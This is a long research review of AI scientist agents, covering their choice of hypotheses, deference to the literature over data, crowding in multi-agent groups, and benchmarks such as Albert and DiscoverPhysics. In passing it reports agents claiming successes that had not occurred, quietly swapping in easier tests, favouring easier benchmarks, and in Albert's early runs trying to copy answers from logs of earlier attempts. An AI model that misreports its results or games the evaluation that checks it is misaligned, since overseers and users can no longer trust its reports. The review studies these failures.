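This kind of substitution is harder to notice than the retreats in the shadow evaluations, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped their ambitious claims openly. In Trehan and Chopra's projects, the ambitious hypothesis could stay in the plan after the code had stopped testing it. Their agents also reported successes that had not occurred. One claimed that its system matched an existing one, although the experiment had produced only a dummy reward signal. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents may have been more honest because the model is newer,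 but their scaffold and instructions were also different.

The fourth attempt produced a paper about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The agents tested whether an existing method for catching a model's false statements could also detect jailbreaks, and found that it often failed. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer wrote that the paper was original mainly in showing the limits of an existing technique. The two failed world-model projects, by contrast, required the agents to modify a complex system in a new way.

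Four projects are too few to show how common such substitutions are, and Trehan and Chopra noted the ones they observed but didn't count them. People also ended most of the failed experiments, so we can't tell whether the agents would have recovered or given up.

A controlled experiment in *The more you automate, the less you see* gives firmer evidence that some systems choose easier tests. The AI Scientist-v2 chose benchmarks from five levels of difficulty. It spread 308 choices about evenly across the levels when it could not see the best published results, but strongly favoured the easier benchmarks across 350 choices when it could. A second system, Agent Laboratory, made more than 80% of its choices from the first four datasets on the list, regardless of their difficulty. Its choices mostly reflected the order of the list, though they might look cautious or bold in a single project.

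*rTaste* (2026) describes a test that could catch hidden substitutions. A research agent registers a follow-up experiment to a published paper, and a separate engineer model carries it out. An auditor who doesn't know which models did the work then lists every difference between the registered experiment and the one the engineer ran. The auditor judges the experiment's faithfulness to the registered plan separately from its research value, to distinguish a cautious proposal from an ambitious one that the engineer simplified.

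### Complete projects in other settings

Kirgis and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, which applies a similar method to the natural sciences. Specialised agent systems wrote full research papers on topics that included machine learning for drug discovery and agent-based modelling, the simulation of many interacting individuals. Experts then compared each paper with a published original that they had not written, so they had less reason to favour the original approach. But the originals were already public, so their answers could have leaked to the agents.

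Agents have done better in other open-ended projects. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, a group of agents took three cognitive science studies with human participants from hypothesis to finished manuscript. People launched and monitored the experiments and chose between versions of the figures, while the agents did the analysis and writing. The paper presents the results as new findings about human cognition, and experts reviewed the manuscripts. The work shows that agents can carry their own project through to new data, but it does not show that they kept to the most ambitious hypothesis they had considered.

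In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents had to develop new methods for problems from five recent papers without seeing the original solutions. They occasionally produced strong results. They could choose their own approach, but they could also run test code to see whether a new method improved the score. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and had to judge for themselves whether a disappointing result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too weak.

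## What do large groups of AI agents choose to study?

Experiments so far give limited evidence that groups of agents avoid the failures of a single agent. Agents in groups check each other's numbers well, but they often settle on the same few topics and methods. A group could in principle do better than one agent, because if one drops an ambitious hypothesis after a weak test, another can take it up, and agents with different starting points should cover more of a subject.

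### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026. Ahmad and Schmidgall work at alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and posted 936 studies on it. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that the subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research.

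*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes laboratories in which AI agents did the research, reviewed each other's studies and organised their own discussions, exchanging about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. In the final week, the agents of one laboratory founded a journal. People ran the laboratories, provided hardware and budgets, and set the research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The range of subjects therefore reflects human choices at least in part. The agents' own preferences are easier to see in the questions they asked within a topic and the kind of answer they looked for.

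The agents were willing to report negative results, which earned the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that models almost never predict the absence of an effect, because an agent can predict an effect and then honestly report that it found none. The low success rate doesn't show that the hypotheses were bold, since weak experiments also produce negative results. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. The agent on the alarm project that Kirgis and colleagues studied made a similar mistake.

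Agents were best at checking work when they could run or read the code. The journal's agent editor examined the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program looked up the answer key. Agents that reviewed only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

### How the studies compared with human preprints

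Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts, without the authors' names, and scored them on a ten-point scale. Maier gives the differences:

| Quality | Agent score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Calibration of claims to evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
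| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage over the human preprints came entirely from one laboratory, the first to join. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly overall from the preprints. The first laboratory used a structured process for replicating results. A laboratory that concentrates on replication would probably score high on rigour and low on novelty, so it may also account for some of the novelty gap.

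That gap is small, and earlier tests found LLM judges unreliable on novelty. In the project's own tests, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a basic check involving text with its words scrambled. The Gemini judges, which also worked from text alone, may have shared the preference for AI-written ideas that Bao and colleagues found in other judges. If so, the true gap could be larger than 0.39.

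### Few new methods in continual learning

A second comparison found a much wider gap. The agents' largest line of research was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the 125 main agent studies on it with 166 papers that leading machine-learning and language conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026.

Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

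But the human papers had passed peer review at conferences that reward new methods, while nobody had selected the agent studies. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a conference accepted 31 of the 125 agent studies, and its reviewers picked all 25 that introduced something new. Their share would rise from 20% to 81%, close to the human figure. If the reviewers instead picked all of the roughly 14 studies whose fix beat the strongest method, that share would rise from 11% to only 45%, still far below the 76% for human papers. Real reviewers are much less accurate, so selection probably explains part of both gaps but is unlikely to explain all of the second.

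Incentives may explain some of the remaining difference. A human author who only diagnoses a problem will struggle to publish at a leading conference, whereas the agents received full credit for a negative result. A fairer test would compare the agent studies with everything people submitted to those conferences, including rejected papers.

### Crowding around an early leader

Agents in a group can also narrow each other's choices. Maier reports that in controlled trials by Ahmad and colleagues, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less.

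Choosing the same approach can be sensible for each agent but bad for the group. Suppose three agents know that three approaches have a 30%, 25% and 20% chance of success. Each agent's best choice is the first. If all three choose it, and it works either for all of them or for none, the group's chance of success is 30%. If the agents split up and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 58%. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. It recommends that groups keep sharing information, because hiding it would make everyone's choices worse, but assign their members to different experiments.

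It is less clear which kinds of information cause crowding. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), agents that read each other's complete solutions converged within one round. The paper suggests that sharing only scores or the causes of failures might preserve independent exploration, but does not test this. The trials by Ahmad and colleagues are evidence against this for scores, though the effect may depend on the task.

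A group can also converge before its members have any results to compare. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked together on the further training of a language model. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their largest source of data, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. The collection made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. At hour 36, one agent noticed that every model the team had trained relied on this collection. It tried other data twice, but dropped both attempts when they scored worse. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining versions of one model. The collection may have been the best choice, but two quick failures with other data are only weak evidence that it was.

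Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, measured crowding directly. Thirteen agents at NVIDIA spent nearly 12 days on a single problem: how to set the weights of a new language model using 141 existing models, without any training. They recorded every result in a shared archive. A program grouped similar contributions and calculated an effective number of ideas from each group's share of the total, *p*:

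$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Four equally popular ideas count as 4, but if one attracts 85% of the contributions and the others 5% each, they count as 1.8.

After the agents had concentrated on a few directions for five days, Zhang and colleagues added displays showing how concentrated the work was and which directions had been neglected, and told eight of the agents to read them first. Within a day, agents began modifying the model's state-space blocks, and the best final method included such changes. The study had no comparison group, so the agents might have changed direction anyway.

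Agents that share their work can still keep some variety in their strategies. In *CORAL* (2026), four agents worked on speeding up a program, and 66% of their record-breaking solutions built on another agent's work. The agents still described their strategies differently. The average overlap between two agents' sets of keywords was 0.43, where 1 means identical sets. If the sets are of equal size, this means that two agents share about 60% of their keywords, although the paper concludes that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique. On a second task, a puzzle about fitting shapes together, the overlap was 0.31, which corresponds to about 47%. Both tasks were verifiable, so a score soon exposes a poor approach. In open-ended research, agents may follow an early leading approach even if it is poor.

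### The same choices without any contact

Agents can make the same choices even when they cannot communicate. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Ko Fujimura gave GPT-6.1 Sol a broad area, applying a new technology to a societal problem, and let it choose its own question. In each of five separate runs, the agent had 12 hours to write a paper using a laptop and public data. It began each run by listing 15 to 17 candidate questions (77 in total) and scoring them on qualities including novelty and feasibility.

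Although no run had access to another, the same resources appeared repeatedly. All five lists of technologies included AlphaEarth, a set of embeddings that represent satellite observations of the Earth's surface, and four of the five papers used annual satellite embeddings. The last two papers relied on the same inventory of American wetlands. The first idea in every run was about heat.

The instructions caused some of this by requiring the agent to use a recent technology with public outputs and check its results against public data, which ruled out many questions. In one run, the second-highest-scoring candidate question was whether software for separating sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because the software's weights were not available. A human researcher might have written to the developers, but the agent's instructions and deadline made that difficult.

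During development, Fujimura had found that one or two sentences about the research area coincided with large changes in what the agents wanted to study:

| Instructions about the area | Main subject of the candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, for future AI research agents | AI models and research practice, 16 of 19 | Whether agents check results less when they support a hypothesis |
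| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | Computer systems, 11 of 15 | Ranking documents in a search system |
| Any field, with a suggestion to consider societal problems | Societal problems, 14 of 15 | Monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water |

The first of these runs used Claude Opus 5.5, the other two used GPT-6.1 Sol, and other instructions also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive. In another computer-science run, seven of the 15 candidates concerned storage, compression or data reuse. The instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing time, and the agent seems to have based research questions on these limits.

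The five final papers scored low on novelty. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 3.0 out of 5 for novelty and 4.4 for correctness, while Meta's Muse Wonder gave them 2.2 and 3.8. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the judge rated the main result as partly predictable from the study's design. No human experts have scored the papers, and their AI authorship was not hidden from the judges.

### Station: agents that must keep to their plans

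Du and Chung built their system, Station, to counter two of these tendencies: following the group and switching to easier questions. It runs six agents, with three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent works alone at first, then gains access to the others' papers and messages. The agents choose their own directions, but they must submit a proposal to a supervising agent and keep to it for at least 60 steps of a 300-step run. The supervisor may not suggest topics, and it rejects nearly all requests to change direction early.

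Every 50 steps, each agent must also review its own work as a human expert would. One set of questions is about whether the agent has been drawn into unproductive tasks that Du and Chung had seen before, such as proving that an unpromising method fails, building endless diagnostic tools or making small changes to the best existing method. These tasks resemble the diagnostic studies that were so common in *A Society of AI Scientists*.

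In their main test, Du and Chung gave the agents the questions from three highly rated conference papers, withheld the results, and counted how many of the original findings the agents reached. The table compares Station with two other systems that had at least as much time for experiments. The range for AI Scientist-v2 covers versions based on three different models.

| Share of findings rediscovered | Station, step 100 | Station, step 300 | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
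|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing network | 72.4% | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 40.7% | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

Station did far better than the alternatives, but the systems differ in so many ways that the reason is uncertain. The models may also have seen the planning paper during training. Tripling the length of the run added almost nothing, and the findings the agents still missed were mostly the deeper ones. In the study of language-model outputs, for example, they found all of the basic patterns but only 18.5% of the findings about how to use them.

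One of the planning paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 for dwelling on minor details. The rater was not independent of the Station project, because Chung co-wrote the planning paper, but that connection would have been a reason to score more generously. Du and Chung call this preference for easy questions the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best. In the memory task, the agents often tried to improve the network's performance, which they could track with a score, and neglected the harder question of how the network remembers and forgets.

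Station's claimed discoveries come from two other tasks, which had no withheld paper. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on another model's apparently unrelated output. The agents studied LoRA, a training method that adds small matrices to a model; a setting called rank determines how much those matrices can change. They found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern, but a later analysis found that it disappears with enough data and a suitable learning rate for each rank.

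The agents then found that training only the model's early layers could restore the trait at a high rank. The preference for cats rose from 4.4% to 30.2%, compared with 5.7% before any training. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with four other animals and saw an increase each time. They screened the agents' findings and compared them with related work themselves, and they describe this result as new to the best of their knowledge. No outside expert judged its novelty.

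In the other task, the agents reduced a vision model's errors by halving the output of one component in each of its last two layers. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40, but on 1,000 new examples the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, while another model gained 12.7. Human researchers had published a similar method and explanation after the agents' training data ended, so the agents probably reached the idea independently.

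These results are evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot discover anything new. They are weaker evidence that agents choose ambitious questions, because people had selected the two topics and had suggested lines of inquiry for each. For subliminal learning, one suggestion was to test the effect of training settings, which is how the agents came to study rank. Restricting the training to early layers was a useful change to an existing experiment, but it kept the experiment's question and assumptions.

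## What happens when the published literature is wrong or silent?

Most tests of AI scientists, including Station's rediscovery tasks, don't show whether an agent reached a correct answer by analysing the data, remembering the literature or ruling out the other options. For example, in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, using a dataset from which they had deleted that gene, PECAM1. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, and received full marks.

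To find out whether an agent's answer depends on the data, a researcher has to change the data and run the agent again. Reading the agent's working is not enough, because two agents could run the same analysis and write the same answer even if only one of them would have answered differently with different data.

Hidden-rule worlds have invented laws, so the textbook answer is wrong or missing. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes keeping the real world and instead removing a known result from the model, along with every paraphrase and supporting fact, to see whether the model can derive it again.

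Researchers can also test for deference to the literature by changing the evidence an agent sees. An agent defers to a published or familiar claim if it keeps the claim after seeing evidence against it. Proposing ideas that resemble earlier papers is not deference in this sense, and neither is failing to run the experiment that would have exposed an error.

### The Albert benchmark

Rowstron and Chadha at ARIA built five worlds for their system Albert, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five laws that were consistent with one another but unlike any on Earth. The laws remain secret to keep them out of future training data.

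Albert had three to six simulated instruments in each world. Its Theorist, Director and Technician worked in their usual loop until the Director submitted a theory. If a run reached 24 hours, the Director had to submit the best theory so far. All the models, from Google and OpenAI, had the same roles and instruments.

Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best one counted. Gemini and GPT models compared the submitted theories with the real laws and voted on how many Albert had found, and people checked many of the results. Rowstron and Chadha give these results for the two newest models:

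| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 laws | 2 laws |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

Assuming five laws per world, or 25 in total, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. Some of the laws in ecology, genetics and physics were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest model compared, and Rowstron and Chadha saw a significant increase in the six months before their June 2026 report.

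The chemistry result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only repeat or slightly extend what they have read, since GPT-5.5 worked out five laws that appear in no book. But these are small worlds with few laws, and their instruments always work. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that worlds written with models' help may contain the kind of law that models find easy to guess.

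The scoring is generous too. Only the best of three runs counts, so a model that solves a world completely in a third of its runs has a 70% chance of a perfect score. There is no penalty for false laws, so a model that finds three laws and invents two more scores the same as one that finds three and marks the rest as unknown. A scientist would much prefer the second model's theory, because the first doesn't show which three laws to trust. Ignoring false laws also hides deference, because a model that misses a law gets the same score whether it substitutes the Earth version or leaves a gap.

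In early runs, some agents also looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to take the answers from them, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run from the others.

### An altered version of a Nobel-winning discovery

An earlier experiment did record the wrong answer a model gave. Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 a task based on the work of Jacques Monod and François Jacob, who showed how some genes control others in the bacterium *E. coli*. Three control genes, P, I and O, affect whether the bacterium makes an enzyme that breaks down lactose. In Ding and Li's version, I blocked production by sending out a chemical, O blocked it physically, and P did nothing, although in the textbook account P is a promoter, which helps to switch production on.

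The model had to discover this with a simulated genetics laboratory that offered 120 possible experiments. It chose the experiments, and one of the researchers ran them and reported the results.

ChatGPT-4 recognised the system. It adapted five hypotheses from the textbook account, including one that P was a promoter, and designed all 12 experiments at once. According to Ding and Li, the results did not support the promoter hypothesis, but the model did not revise it or test it further, and concluded that its findings agreed with the established account. Ding and Li called this incremental discovery because the model had drawn every hypothesis from existing knowledge and not treated any result as unexpected.

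The model scored 1 out of 4, for identifying the role of the I gene. People who did the same task in a 1997 study also found it hard, averaging 1.67 with a standard deviation of 1.00, so the model's score was not unusual for a person. People differed more from the model in how they worked, trying about eight types of hypothesis on average, compared with the model's two, and using each result to choose the next experiment.

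Two runs on consecutive days in April 2024 are weak support for a general conclusion about AI. By Ding and Li's own count, the first run included none of the key experiments on single-chromosome cells with a faulty P gene, so the model may have had little evidence to ignore. The task also kept the genes' real names, which gave the model good reason to expect the textbook mechanism.

ChatGPT-4 planned everything in one go, while the newer Albert's Theorist reads the latest results before it proposes anything new. GPT-5.5's success in the chemistry world contradicts Ding and Li's broader claim that current systems cannot make discoveries outside their training data. It does not address their observation that ChatGPT-4 kept a familiar claim when the data contradicted it, which still needs testing on newer models.

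### Altered laws of physics

Physics makes it easy to control how far a law departs from the familiar one. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered known equations from 12 areas of physics to make 324 tasks. Under an altered law, for example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. An AI agent experiments on a simulated system and submits an equation. GPT-5 recovered the right equation in 75.9% of tasks overall, but in only 40.3% of those where the law was part of a complex system.

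A model could do well on such tasks by starting from the textbook equation and adjusting it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 22 worlds whose physics differs fundamentally from the textbook version. Some contain invisible particles or an extra dimension, and in one the force between particles periodically reverses. The agent places particles, watches how they move, and submits a program that predicts their motion, along with a written explanation. It passes only if the predictions have an error below 10% and a language model using an expert's marking guide gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

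| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.4, and with eight or fewer rounds of experiments it also gave better explanations than Claude Opus 4.7. But its explanations stopped improving significantly after the fourth round, while its predictions continued to get more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on one law early and then adjust its numbers. Claude's explanations kept improving up to the sixteenth round, the last one tested.

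Settling on a law early resembles what the agents in the shadow evaluations did. It is not quite deference to the literature, since a model can become attached to a law it invented. But many of GPT-5.5's failures came from never considering the right kind of law, even though the prompt had warned every model that the laws might differ from our own. Familiarity with known physics could well explain those failures.

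The agents in these tests knew that there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no such hint and no assigned task, and let them explore a simulated room of balls and boxes. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law, and a fifteenth followed ordinary physics. Of 12 models, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made any discoveries, in 16.7% of its runs.

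To meet the standard, a report had to state the law in full, including the conditions under which it applied, and support every claim with experiments. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs but never supplied adequate evidence. GPT-6 Astra's reports were nearly always well supported, but most described only part of the law. For instance, one established that two red balls attracted each other but not how the attraction changed with distance.

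The logs include an example of an agent missing an anomaly. In one room, a force drove a red ball north, and any push or throw paused that force for ten units of time. GPT-6 Astra noticed that the ball started moving only after a delay, postponed the collision test it had planned, and worked out the cause. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar delay and continued with its plan.

When GPT-6 Astra was told to look for altered laws and given a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose from 7 of 42 runs to 12 of 42 (28.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the agent stopped after about 40 turns in either case.

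The opposite error appeared in the room with ordinary physics. Across all the models, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports on this room for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. DeepSeek's model concluded that a grey floor tile had lower friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before each push. An agent that distrusted every textbook might find more of the altered laws, but it would also make more mistakes like this one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has 118 problems, each with a real-data version and an altered-equation version, and comparing results on the two could measure both errors.

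Most of these tests lack a human comparison, so it is hard to know how well a physicist would do. Wu, Zhang and Zhang's *BBQ-Bench* compared models and people on the simpler task of identifying hidden mathematical functions by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Recent models did better than the people.

### What agents do when the data contradict them

An agent that fails to find an invented law may simply have designed poor experiments. Zhang and Li tested deference more directly, with 18 questions from an existing biology benchmark, based on data about which genes are active in individual cells. For each question they prepared several versions of the data:

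- In a neutral version they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which left the right answer unchanged.
- In a withdrawn version they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene.
- In a reversed version they made the data support a different answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell.

A calculation fixed in advance confirmed that each change to the data had the intended effect. The agents received the same instructions every time and had no web access. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when they removed the evidence, and switched when they reversed the evidence.

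| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The models could answer most of the questions without opening a file. When the data pointed to a different answer, the Claude agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Neutral changes to the data made no more difference than running the agent again, so random variation does not explain these results. Haiku, the least accurate model, followed reversed data most often, though with so few models this may be a coincidence.

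Zhang and Li then tested whether prior knowledge was responsible. In ten questions about genes, they replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, their accuracy barely changed, which shows they could still do the analysis. When the evidence was reversed, the agents followed it in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. This is the best available evidence that agents defer to what they already know, because only the gene names had changed. Hiding the names also removes other clues to meaning, so Zhang and Li regard prior knowledge as an important cause but not necessarily the only one.

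The results from runs with withdrawn evidence are less informative. The agents said in only 35% of those runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in most of that 35% they still gave the original answer. But the benchmark required an answer from a fixed list, and an agent could still reach the right one by eliminating the others. When Zhang and Li added "insufficient data" as an option, the credit for keeping the original answer fell by more than half.

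The wording of a question may also matter. An agent asked which gene identifies a type of cell could take this as a question about biology in general, and the textbook answer would then be correct whatever the file contained. The agents also had some incentive to ignore the data, since the benchmark marks answers against the original key. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, an agent that followed the reversed evidence scored lower than one that ignored it. Language models acting as judges made the same mistake until Zhang and Li told them to grade how well the answer fitted the evidence.

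### Ignored results and retracted papers

Direct evidence of deference is limited. Apart from Ding and Li's two runs, it comes mainly from these 18 questions in one branch of biology. Other studies describe behaviour that might result from deference but also has other explanations.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, who found unused evidence in 68% of agents' records, also found that the agent never updated a belief in 71% of records and revised one because a result had refuted it in only 26%. The 26% is a share of all records, including those in which no result contradicted the agent, so it does not mean that agents ignored three-quarters of refutations. Evidence went unused most often, in 82% of records, in routine tasks such as running a molecular simulation, where there was hardly any published claim to defend. This suggests that agents were generally careless with results more than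 they were deferential to the literature.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in the records. Newer models have overtaken all three. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) similarly reports that an agent with only a planning tool moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never explicitly updated a belief. An agent may still update a belief without recording it.

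Retracted papers are another case where the literature is wrong. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether journals had retracted them. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. They almost never labelled a sound paper as retracted, with 28 false positives among 34,070 articles. They answered no for most articles, retracted or not, which is the right answer for nearly all papers.

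If a model has no information about a retraction, its reliance on the paper reflects missing knowledge rather than deference to the literature. To test for deference, a researcher would show the model the retraction notice, or the data that discredited the paper, and then check whether its later hypotheses still relied on the finding. An agent that works from memory could still build a research plan on discredited results without noticing, which is a good reason to have it check the sources online.

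### When is it reasonable to trust the literature?

Keeping a published claim after one contrary result is often the right decision. Suppose many laboratories have replicated a finding, so that it has a 99% chance of being true, and then a single noisy experiment contradicts it. If the finding is false, the experiment would give a contrary result 80% of the time. If it is true, errors would still produce a contrary result 5% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two chances:

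$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{0.05}{0.80}\approx 6.2$$

Odds of 6.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 86%. A scientist should be less confident in the finding but still believe it. A second contrary result would reduce the probability to 28%, and a third to about 2%. These figures hold only if the experiments are independent. Three measurements with the same badly calibrated instrument could all be wrong for the same reason, so a result from a different method is stronger evidence than a repeat.

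The starting probability matters just as much. In *DiscoverPhysics*, the prompt warned the agents that familiar laws might not apply. If an agent therefore gives a textbook law a 50% chance of being true, one contrary result of the same quality lowers that to 6%, and the agent would be wrong to keep believing the law.

Zhang and Li's agents had no such warning. An agent that finds a well-known marker gene active in the wrong type of cell has good grounds to suspect a mislabelled file, and here it would have been right to suspect the data, because the researchers had altered them. But a careful scientist would mention that suspicion, and in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never pointed out a conflict. Agents did not follow the data much more often when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells; they followed 67%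 of these reversals. When Zhang and Li asked the agents to state separately whether the data supported their answer, agents claimed full support in only 13% of the runs that had kept the original answer, so some of them had apparently recognised that the evidence was lacking and still gave the familiar answer.

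## Why do AI systems prefer safe hypotheses, and which remedies work?

When Zhang and Li hid the names of genes, their agents followed the evidence much more often. Changing one condition in this way can also help explain why AI systems propose and pursue safe hypotheses. Researchers have suggested causes at every stage, from training a model to selecting its ideas. Several of these causes have a matching remedy, and if applying it makes the ideas more adventurous, that supports the explanation.

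### Training towards typical answers

People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference tuning passes this bias on to language models. If raters score familiar answers slightly higher, tuning makes those answers more likely, even when an unusual answer is just as good.

The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Let *p* be the probability that the base model, meaning the model after pre-training but before any further training, gives to an idea. Raters reward the idea for its quality *u* and add a bonus for familiarity, which Zhang and colleagues represent by the logarithm of *p*. The reward for idea *i* is then

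$$r_i = u_i + a\log p_i$$

where *a* is the strength of the raters' bias. Tuning looks for new probabilities *q* that earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of strength *b* for leaving the base model:

$$\sum_i q_i\,(u_i + a\log p_i)\; -\; b\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The second sum is zero if tuning changes nothing, and it grows as *q* moves away from *p*. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one idea to another brings no gain. This means that the following quantity must be the same for every idea:

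$$u_i + a\log p_i + b\log p_i - b\log q_i = \text{constant}$$

Solving for *q* gives

$$q_i \propto p_i^{\,1+a/b}\; e^{u_i/b}$$

When ideas are equally good, the last factor cancels, leaving *p* raised to the power 1 + *a*/*b*. Any bias towards familiar text makes this power greater than 1, so likely ideas become even more likely at the expense of unlikely ones.

Take three equally good ideas and a bias exactly as strong as the penalty, so that *a*/*b* = 1 and the power is 2.

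| | Idea A | Idea B | Idea C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before tuning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Squared | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Probability after tuning (divided by the total, 0.46) | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Tuning reduces the chance that a user who asks 20 times will see idea C at least once from 88% to 36%. If the penalty were only a third as strong as the bias, the chance would be less than 2%.

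A rare idea can still be chosen if raters recognise that it is better than the others. But raters don't yet know whether a new hypothesis is true, so many hypotheses will look about equally good to them, and they may then choose the most familiar.

To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters found the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of *a* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. These estimates should not be used directly in the formula, because they came from ordinary questions to an assistant and used average probabilities per word fragment, but they do support its main assumption that *a* is greater than zero.

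The same study gives a reason to doubt that rater bias is the main cause. It measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model with saved copies from each stage of training. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers, and 10.8% after preference tuning. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model was trained on raters' preferences. Some of that loss may be harmless, since a base model's output is often off-task.

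*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can raise or lower the diversity of a model's outputs toward a target, depending on the model and the data. The raters' bias is harder to correct, because collecting more ratings only adds raters with the same taste.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for, for example, five answers, each with its probability, and can add that every probability should be below 0.10. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical one, but asking for a distribution of jokes should produce something closer to the range the base model learned.

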